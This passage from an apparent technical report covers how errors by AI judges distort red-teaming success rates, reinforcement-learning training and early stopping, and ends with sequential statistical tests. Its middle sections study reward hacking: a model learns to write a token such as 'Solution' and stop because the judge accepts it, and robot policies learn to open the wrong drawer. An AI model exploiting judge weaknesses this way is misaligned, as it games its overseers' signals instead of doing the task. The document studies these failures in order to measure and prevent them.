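The table can't be used to rank the judges across studies, because each study defined harm differently. FAR.AI's reviewers required specific, usable guidance, while those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful. Timm and colleagues had reviewers relabel only the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. This reduced the false positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%, but couldn't reveal cases where the judge and the first reviewer had made the same mistake.

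A judge's error rate depends on the responses it grades. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times with no attack. Outside biology, where filters blocked nearly everything, the judge marked a response as a success for one of 288 requests. With a false positive rate of 2.3% on every response, it would have done so for about 60. The judge evidently makes far fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the responses in the labelled set, so an operator needs labelled responses from the attack being measured.

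### When the search finds nothing

A search may also end without a single mark. If $n$ independent responses include no harmful ones, the highest rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 520 clean responses, the harmful rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

The rule holds only if the judge would have caught every harmful response. If it catches only a share $t$ of them, the limit becomes $3/(nt)$. With FAR.AI's miss rate of 23.6%, $t$ is 0.764 and the limit rises to 0.75%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns, which would raise the limit to 2.9%. The paper argues that without independent human labels, a judge's rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate, because $t$ is unknown.

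Measuring $t$ is hardest on the targets that appear safest. Timm and colleagues' reviewers labelled 100 responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after relabelling, found none harmful. They therefore could not measure the judge's miss rate on those models, and the 23.6% comes entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

Repeated tries on one behaviour aren't fully independent. If a system makes 100 tries on each of ten behaviours and all 1,000 fail, treating the tries as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate. But if each behaviour either breaks easily or never breaks, the test has effectively sampled only ten behaviours, and as many as 26% of similar ones could still be breakable.

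Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a model gives harmful responses either 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean responses multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. When the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean responses can't double the odds in favour of the safer model.

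If a search finds no harmful responses, that result applies only to that search, because the rate of harmful responses depends on the prompts as well as the model. Timm and colleagues tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled prompt variants and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. A variant counted as a success if the judge flagged the model's responses to at least 75% of the requests in one subject area.

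| Target | Random variants that succeeded | Expert variants that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The rule of three puts the success rate of random variants of this kind at no more than about 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This bound doesn't apply to expert variants, which were 12 times as likely to succeed as random ones against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 500 expert failures are therefore useful evidence, but they depend on one person's choices. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, and they say that finding nothing doesn't guarantee security.

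The 75% requirement makes scattered false positives very unlikely to produce a success, unlike a rule that stops at the first mark. The bigger concern is that the judge misses successful responses. At its average error rates, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to mark 75% of them. Since 63 random variants passed on Grok 4.5, the judge probably misses fewer responses from some variants than from others. Still, a count of zero under this rule doesn't rule out variants that work on most requests.

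Kaur shows that a better search can be more useful than a longer one. If a procedure would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failure to break a model multiplies the odds that it is safe by nine. A procedure that breaks both kinds of model 90% of the time has the same success rate against unsafe models, but its failure provides no evidence about which kind it was testing.

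### What a report needs to state

One harmful response that a person has confirmed is enough to show that a target can fail, whatever the judge's error rate, but reporting a success rate requires more evidence.

A red-teaming report should say whether each search stopped at the first response the judge marked as a success, the maximum number of tries per behaviour, and how many tries the searches used. Giving the success rate after one try, ten tries and the full budget lets readers compare it with studies that used smaller budgets. The judge's true and false positive rates should come from responses to the attacks in the report, separately for each target and method. Reviewers need to label some unmarked responses too, because a sample of marked ones can't show what the judge missed. Keeping every response and verdict also helps with later reanalysis. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run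 new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail they needed.

Finally, a report should give the success rate both before and after confirmation. For the audit example above, with a limit of 100 tries, the write-up could be: "We tested 1,000 behaviours with up to 100 tries each and stopped at the first response the judge marked as harmful. The judge marked a response for 600 behaviours (60%). Reviewers checked a random 100 of these and confirmed 55, which gives a corrected rate of 33% (28% to 38%). We did not continue the searches that had stopped on a harmless response."

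## Ending reinforcement learning episodes on a judge's verdict

A false stop in best-of-n sampling or red-teaming spoils one result. In reinforcement learning, it also changes the generator, so the same kind of wrong candidate can become more common in later attempts.

In reinforcement learning, the generator is the policy, the model that chooses the actions in each episode, such as a robot's attempt to open a drawer. A reward is a number the policy receives after an action, often 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the policy can expect from that point on. The algorithm estimates this value from experience.

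### What a false stop teaches

In much of the training of language models, the model writes a single complete answer, the judge scores it, and the score becomes the reward. If the judge wrongly accepts the answer, the model gets a reward it didn't earn, but the episode doesn't end early, because the answer was already complete.

In multi-step training, the judge may look at the state after every step and end the episode as soon as it accepts. A false stop then has four effects:

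1. The policy receives a reward for a task it hasn't done.
2. The algorithm treats the state as final and sets the value of everything after it to zero.
3. The steps that led there gain value, so the policy takes them more often.
4. The robot or simulator resets, so the policy never sees how to finish the task from that state.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a policy could learn either of two routines. One does the task properly and succeeds at step 20 with probability 0.5. The other makes a move at step 3 that the judge wrongly accepts with probability 0.45. If an acceptance pays 1, the two routines are worth

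$$0.5 \times 0.99^{20} = 0.41 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.45 \times 0.99^{3} = 0.44.$$

Training therefore favours the false acceptance, even though it earns the reward less often and never completes the task. With a discount factor of 0.995, training would narrowly favour completing the task. But if the false acceptance had a probability of 0.5 or more, training would favour it at any discount factor below 1.

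False stops also distort value estimates when the policy behaves correctly. Suppose a policy at step 3 would reach a genuine success at step 20 half the time if it were not interrupted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of its state is $0.5 \times 0.99^{17} = 0.42$. If the judge wrongly ends 45% of episodes at step 3 and gives a reward of 1, the algorithm will instead learn a value of $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.42 = 0.68$. It will also have 45% fewer episodes for learning the last 17 steps.

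A judge that checks after every step has many chances to make a mistake. On finished phone tasks, the judges GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had false positive rates of about 3% and 14%. If the same rates applied to each step of an unfinished 20-step episode and the errors were independent, GPT-5.2 would end 46% of episodes too early and Qwen 95%. The real figures would probably be lower, since a half-done task is often easy to reject and a judge may repeat its verdict on similar screens. Still, a judge needs to be tested on unfinished episodes before it is used to train a phone or browser agent this way.

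### True end states and time limits

Episodes also end because time runs out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when the policy reaches a state after which no further reward is available, and it is truncated when an arbitrary cutoff ends it while the policy could still have earned rewards.

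Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out how a learning algorithm should treat the two. After each step, the algorithm moves its value estimate towards a target $y$:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true end state} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{at every other step, including a timeout.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\hat v(s')$ is the current estimate of the next state's value. Current software makes the same distinction. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, sets the next state's value to zero after a termination and uses a supplied estimate after a truncation.

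If the algorithm treats a timeout as a true end state, it learns that no reward can follow. Pardo and colleagues show this on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, where each episode lasts at most three steps. An algorithm that treated timeouts as true ends learned to head for the closer goal. With the correct target, which includes the reward expected after a timeout, it learned to head for the more valuable goal, even from cells more than three steps away. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

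The opposite mistake is to ignore a time limit that is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues describe a game in which jumping earns 1 point but every step after that loses 1, so the best plan is to jump at the last moment. A policy that can't tell how much time is left does best by never jumping. By the same reasoning, an agent with only 20 turns to finish a job should have the number of remaining turns in its input.

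A correct acceptance is a true end state if the task offers no further reward, but a false acceptance isn't, because the drawer is still shut and the robot could carry on. The software records both as terminations. Pardo and colleagues recommend using the second target for any early ending that the environment itself didn't cause. For a false stop in the example above, with the reward corrected to 0, this would give a target of about 0.42 instead of 1.

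The algorithm can't apply this correction by itself, since it can't distinguish false acceptances from genuine ones. Treating every acceptance as a truncation wouldn't solve the problem, because the false rewards would remain and the algorithm would add nonexistent future rewards to every genuine success.

### When training survives a noisy judge

False rewards don't always ruin training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse single-answer training with GRPO, a common method for language models. The model writes several answers to each question, and the judge marks each answer 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each mark, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average marks more likely.

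A correct answer gets an average mark of $t$, the judge's true positive rate, and a wrong answer gets an average mark of $f$, its false positive rate. The difference is Youden's J, which the section on red-teaming used to check a corrected success rate:

$$J = t - f.$$

If $w$ is the chance that the model answers wrongly, the simplest version of the theory gives its rate of change as

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

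where $\tau$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the outcome. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, as long as $J$ stays positive.

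The base rate doesn't affect the direction of training, which is a big difference from search. The judge in the running example accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.85. On a task with a base rate of 2%, only 27% of the answers it accepts are correct, but training on its verdicts should still improve the model. Progress would be slow at first, about 80 times slower by this equation than with a base rate of 50%. If the model never produces a correct answer, training has no correct answers to reinforce and can't help.

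To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They created judges with known error rates by randomly flipping some of a test suite's verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
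| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results change direction at $J = 0$, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the models with noisy judges were still behind, so the results don't show that noisy judges lead to the same final accuracy as perfect ones.

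Of the two judges with a $J$ of 0.3, the one that accepted wrong answers but never rejected a correct one did worse than the one with no false positives. The equation explains this better at the start of training, when the marks from the judge with no false positives vary less, so $\sigma$ is smaller and learning is about 2.3 times as fast. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to the theory's predictions for late training, but those predictions favour the judge that did worse.

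### A training run that collapsed

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge to compare each response with the reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). The model had learned to write an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and then stop, and the judge kept marking these responses as correct.

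On ordinary answers, the same judge agreed closely with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and it was 94% accurate on a public benchmark for judges. But when the researchers gave it ten responses with no content, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions, it accepted them 67% of the time on average and 91% in the worst case.

Other judges had the same weakness. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as an answer to 54% of school-level maths problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 58% of harder ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current judges. This kind of test is easy to repeat before a training run.

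Some obvious remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced the 72B model's average false positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised a 7B model's from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked very well on maths, where the judge only has to compare two answers. It reduced the 72B model's rate from 88% to zero on the school-level problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions.

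### Why both results can hold

Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, so no wrong answer was more likely to pass than any other. A real judge makes some mistakes consistently, and training makes wrong answers that exploit them more common. The judge's false positive rate then rises even though the judge hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues mention that error rates may drift during training, but leave this to future work.

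A small calculation shows how this can happen. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. Applied here, the result is that training multiplies the initial share of each kind of answer by $e^{ka}$, where $a$ is the rate at which the judge accepts that kind and $k$ is the strength of training, and then rescales the shares to total 100%. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but 95% of answers that use a certain trick. At first, one answer in 1,000 uses the trick.

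| Strength of training $k$ | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Trick | $J$ on current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 94.0% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 94.3% | 0% | 5.7% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 57.4% | 0% | 42.6% | −0.05 |
| 150 | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% | −0.05 |

$J$ is 0.85 before training, which suggests that training will succeed. Accuracy rises to 99%, but by then almost all the remaining wrong answers use the trick, so $J$ has fallen nearly to zero, and the model then slowly collapses.

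Real training can collapse even if the judge accepts the trick less often than a correct answer, because a model can't always produce a correct answer. On a question that it solves 30% of the time, an honest attempt passes this judge with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.305$. If the judge accepted "Solution" alone 67% of the time, writing that word and stopping would earn more than twice the expected reward. The model can also reuse the word on many questions, but it has to work out each correct answer separately.

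### Success detectors that end robot episodes

Robotics researchers use learned success detectors because a real robot has no built-in signal that a task is complete. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. A reward model used camera images to assign rewards during each attempt, and it ended the episode when it judged the task complete. Otherwise, the episode ended after 240 steps. The policy began with a 20% success rate and trained for about 40 minutes with each of two reward models.

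| Reward model | Correct acceptances in training | False acceptances in training | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm moved the wrong object, which ended the episode and reinforced the mistake. Only 12% of its acceptances were correct, yet the policy still improved. The paper doesn't report how many failures each model rejected, so the false positive rates are unknown. The two models also gave different rewards throughout the episode, so false stops may not explain the whole gap. Each final success rate comes from only 20 trials.

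False acceptances did more damage in a task with two stages, where the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. RoboReward often accepted the first stage when the corn had landed near the pot, so the program moved on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the success rate was still 20%, and the arm often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%.

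Robometer had made no errors on the earlier task, but it made some when Luo and colleagues used it to judge a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They applied the same success threshold as Liang and colleagues to 4,464 recorded episodes.

| Outcome | Episodes | Accepted by Robometer | Average step of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 2,009 | 73% | 295 |
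| Opened the wrong drawer | 1,130 | 89% | 236 |
| Failed in some other way | 1,325 | 2% | 297 |

Across all failures, Robometer's false positive rate was 42%, which gives a $J$ of 0.31 and looks safe under the theory of Rad and colleagues. But $J$ is −0.16 if only wrong-drawer episodes are counted as failures. Robometer also accepted the wrong drawer about 59 steps sooner, which would make the reward worth 1.8 times as much with a discount factor of 0.99.

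Robometer detected that the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues rescored a different set of 3,584 episodes with an instruction to open the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one.

They then trained policies on several rewards, starting from an initial policy that opened the middle drawer in 17% of episodes and the wrong drawer in 14%.

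| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's score at the end of the episode | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Step-by-step reward that stops at the first acceptance | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| The simulator's record of whether the task was complete | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last increase in wrong-drawer failures is within the margin of error. Someone who watched only the success rate would have thought all three rewards were working. In the runs for the middle row, the simulator ran every episode for its full 300 steps and only calculated the reward as if the episode had ended at the acceptance. The false reward alone was therefore enough to cause the damage.

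Luo and colleagues explain this with the formula used in the previous table. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives. Most of the starting policy's failures achieved very little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above those failures and only slightly below genuine success, so it became more common along with genuine success.

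A false stop does less harm if it only hands control to another model than if it also rewards a policy in training for unfinished work. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied robots in which a planning model gives short instructions to a control model. A success detector decides when the robot has carried out each instruction, but its verdicts don't train either model. The system tolerated moderate detector errors, but large ones reduced its performance significantly. A planner that regains control too early can look at the scene and repeat the instruction.

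### Changing the rule, and what it costs

The two-routine example shows what various changes would achieve. The table assumes that the judge always accepts a finished task, and that both the finished task and the state the judge wrongly accepts stay unchanged until the episode ends.

| Rule | Value of genuine routine | Value of false routine |
|---|---|---|
| End and pay at the first acceptance | 0.41 | 0.44 |
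| Judge only the state at step 20 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Require three acceptances in a row, independent errors | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Require three acceptances in a row, same error each time | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Check 10% of acceptances and cancel false rewards | 0.41 | 0.39 |

If the judge's first acceptance earns the reward but doesn't end the episode, the policy observes the later steps, but the false routine is still worth 0.44. Judging only the final state removes the advantage of finishing early, but it makes episodes longer. If the limit is 240 steps and genuine successes come at step 20, each successful episode takes 12 times as long, which matters a great deal on a real robot. The policy might also undo its work before the end. The judge should give the reward only once, because a policy that collected 1 at every accepted step could earn up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. None of these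 changes helps if the judge also scores the wrong outcome higher in the final state, as the result for Robometer's end-of-episode score shows.

Ending an episode only after the judge has accepted several times in a row adds only a few steps per episode. This works well against brief errors, such as when an arm momentarily blocks the camera's view, but it hardly helps when the judge can't identify which drawer the instruction means, because judging the same drawer again will probably produce the same verdict.

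Auditing accepted episodes requires labels. Checking 10% of them is enough in the table because the two routines are so close in value. If the judge accepted the false routine 90% of the time, reviewers would have to check more than half. A person could easily have watched all 51 of RoboReward's acceptances, but each of Luo and colleagues' training runs had 5,040 episodes. When an audit finds a false stop, the operator should cancel the reward and relabel the ending as a truncation, so that the algorithm no longer treats the state as final.

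Reviewers can get more from the same effort by choosing some episodes that show warning signs, such as an unusually early acceptance or a sudden drop in answer length. A second detector could also help choose them. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tests detectors that examine only episodes already marked as successes and predict which ones actually failed, using either the speed of the robot's joints or the object's position in the final image. It mainly measures the share of false successes that a detector catches.

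An audit before training takes fewer resources. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy for 120 to 512 episodes, labelled the outcomes and checked whether any wrong-object failure scored higher on average than the episodes it competed with. In all nine of their studies, this check correctly predicted whether such failures would increase, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The check can only find failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

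The final policy also needs a test that doesn't involve the judge. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots on a model's rewards alone, but measures success with signals that neither the policy nor the reward model sees during training. *GroundedDream* (2026) also measures success independently, for a policy trained partly on imagined episodes. Its success classifier was right on 468 of 500 test videos, but the published counts imply that it accepted 24 of the 224 failures, or 11%. An independent test keeps such errors out of the reported success rate, though they can still affect what the policy learns.

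The operator can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, which requires no labels. In Rad and colleagues' theory, this limit prevents total collapse, but a judge with a negative $J$ still leaves the model worse than it started. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

Retraining the judge deals with the cause. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary training examples and trained a 7B judge on the whole set. It accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its agreement with human labels was 0.90. An earlier judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted them 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% in the worst case, so the extra examples mainly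 improved the worst case. The test used a fixed list of responses, and a policy in training might find others that the judge accepts.

In simulation, editing the images a judge scores can replace new labels. Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record.

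An updated judge needs a new threshold and new measurements of its error rates on the current policy's outputs. Any stored episodes still contain the old judge's rewards, and the value estimates still reflect them. The operator has to rescore or discard those episodes and give the estimates time to adjust, or the policy will keep learning from the old judge's mistakes.

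## Statistical rules for repeated checking and early stopping

Robot episodes, agent loops and red-teaming searches all give a judge repeated chances to stop by mistake. Clinical trials have the same problem. Doctors want to end a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better, so they analyse the results while patients are still joining, and each analysis is another chance to see a difference that isn't there. Statisticians have worked out how large this risk is and how to limit it. Most of their methods carry over to judges, with one important exception.

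### Repeating a 5% test

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the two treatments work equally well". The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so it gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real difference. This rate assumes that the researchers fix the number of patients in advance and test once. If they test repeatedly as the data accumulate and stop at the first significant result, a form of optional stopping, the false positive rate is higher.

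In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated checking raises the false-positive rate. The yes/no figures below are theirs, as reproduced in Ludbrook (2003), *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. The other figures come from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

| Number of 5% tests | False positives with measurements | False positives with yes/no outcomes |
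|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The yes/no figures are lower because the earliest tests can't reach significance. A significant result needs at least six outcomes in a row favouring the same treatment, which happens 3.1% of the time if the treatments are equal.

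*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 20,000 school trials of a treatment with no effect, testing after every ten pupils per group. The false positive rate was already 19.5% by the tenth test and reached 37.6% by the hundredth. Each test reuses all the earlier data, so its result is correlated with the previous ones. With $n$ pupils per group at one test and $m$ at a later one, the correlation is $\sqrt{n/m}$. The results at 990 and 1,000 pupils are therefore almost identical (a correlation of 0.995), while those at 10 and 1,000 are nearly independent (0.1).

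This also explains the last row of the table. Every hundredfold increase in the data gives another, nearly independent chance of a false positive, and a study with no limit on its length gets infinitely many such chances. Formally, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the difference, measured in standard errors, will eventually pass any fixed threshold.

Informal precautions don't solve the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) tested the precaution of ignoring a significant result in an online experiment until the sample is larger than a sample-size calculator recommends for the observed effect. With 10,000 observations, the error rate was still more than twice the intended 5%.

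### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a test for checking munitions that allows a decision after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses, which for a judge could be that a candidate is correct or that it is wrong. Suppose the judge has a true positive rate $t$ of 0.9 and a false positive rate $f$ of 0.3, and that repeated calls on the same candidate are independent. After $a$ acceptances and $r$ rejections, the likelihood ratio is

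$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{t}{f}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{1-t}{1-f}\right)^{r} = 3^{a}\left(\frac{1}{7}\right)^{r}.$$

Each acceptance triples the odds that the candidate is correct, and each rejection divides them by seven. The operator chooses $\alpha$, the share of wrong candidates that may pass, and $\beta$, the share of correct ones that may fail. The rule is then

$$\text{pass if } \Lambda \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{fail if } \Lambda \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{otherwise call the judge again.}$$

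If both error rates are 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Two straight acceptances give a ratio of 9, which isn't enough, but three give 27 and the candidate passes. Two straight rejections give 1/49 and the candidate fails. A candidate that starts with a rejection needs five acceptances in a row to pass.

Over all possible sequences of verdicts, this test passes 3.4% of wrong candidates and fails 1.8% of correct ones, taking an average of about four calls for either kind. A single call would pass 30% of wrong candidates. Wald's boundaries are approximations, and both error rates are below 5% here because the ratio usually jumps well past a boundary instead of landing on it.

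The test always ends eventually if the observations are independent, but it takes longest when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* claims that it may never end in that situation, and gives this as a reason why few clinical trials use it. For a borderline candidate that the judge accepts 64% of the time, the test would take about six calls on average and the outcome would be close to a coin toss, so an operator might prefer to send such candidates to a person.

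The 5% limit applies to the false positive rate, so the chance that an accepted candidate is correct still depends on the base rate. If 2% of a task's candidates are correct, a candidate with three straight acceptances has only a 36% chance of being correct, and it would take seven straight acceptances to reach 95%.

### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Doctors can rarely check a trial after every patient. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had interim analyses, commonly every four to six months. Respondents for 38 of the trials answered a question about stopping rules, and 22 of those trials had none.

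Pocock's remedy is to use the same stricter threshold at every look, chosen so that the total error rate is 5%. The threshold is 0.0294 for two looks, 0.0158 for five and 0.0106 for ten. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts out very strict and relaxes. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give both for five looks, in standard errors:

$$z_k = 2.41 \ \text{(Pocock)}, \qquad z_k = 2.04\sqrt{5/k} \ \text{(O'Brien-Fleming)},$$

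where $k$ is the number of the look. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, an online textbook chapter, lists the equivalent p-values, along with a simpler rule from Haybittle and Peto that controls the total only approximately.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
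| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but harder to get a significant result at the end. It also needs a larger maximum sample. In an example in the same chapter, a trial that would need 168 patients with a single test needs up to 200 with five looks, though it will often stop sooner.

The choice of boundary can decide whether a result counts as significant, so researchers who choose it after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Pocock illustrates his rule with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if there had been five looks at the data. The fifth look gave a p-value of about 0.039. That misses Pocock's threshold of 0.0158, and he called the difference "interesting but inconclusive". It would have just passed the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 0.0417.

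Both rules assume equally spaced looks, but real trials seldom have them. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial randomised 3,837 patients to the drug propranolol or a placebo and planned seven looks with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. At the sixth look, the difference in deaths was 2.82 standard errors, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. But the monitoring board had scheduled its meetings by calendar date rather than after equal numbers of deaths, and nobody knew what the boundary should have been if the board had called an extra meeting.

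Lan and DeMets solved this by treating the 5% as a budget. Before the trial, the researchers choose a function $\alpha(u)$ that gives the amount of error they may have spent once they have collected a fraction $u$ of the planned data. Two functions that approximate the earlier boundaries are

$$\alpha(u) = 2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{u}}\right) \ \text{(O'Brien-Fleming)}, \qquad \alpha(u) = 0.05\,\ln\big(1+(e-1)u\big) \ \text{(Pocock)},$$

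where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halfway through, the first has spent 0.6% and the second 3.1%. At each look, the researchers set the boundary so that it uses up only the newly available amount. They don't have to fix the number or dates of the looks, but they do need to know how much data they plan to collect in total. DeMets and Lan report that someone who timed the looks as dishonestly as possible could about double the error rate, and that ordinary changes of schedule have little effect.

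Another option is to require more than one significant result. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, point out that this allows a less strict threshold at each look. For example, if each of ten looks has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the average number of false positives is 0.25, so the chance of five or more is at most 5%, however closely the looks are correlated.

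### Betting against a hypothesis

E-values remove the need to plan the amount of data. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the payout from a \$1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a large payout is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

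Take the judge from Wald's test. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is wrong, in which case each call has at most a 30% chance of an acceptance. A bet pays three times the stake if the judge accepts and a seventh of it if the judge rejects. If the candidate is wrong, the average payout on \$1 is at most $0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{7} = 1$ dollar. A gambler who starts with \$1 and stakes everything on each call might see this:

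| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | accept | accept | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Money | \$3.00 | \$9.00 | \$1.29 | \$3.86 | \$11.57 | \$34.71 |

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give the formal definitions. The gambler's money $M_n$ is a test martingale if it starts at 1, never goes below zero and, under the null hypothesis, has an expected value after each bet equal to its value before the bet. Ville's inequality then says that

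$$P\left(M_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose the gambler goes home after reaching \$20. If the null hypothesis is true, the average amount taken home can't exceed \$1, so the gambler can reach \$20 at most one time in 20. The operator can therefore check after every call and stop at any time while keeping the error rate at or below 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. In the table, the gambler passes \$20 on the sixth call.

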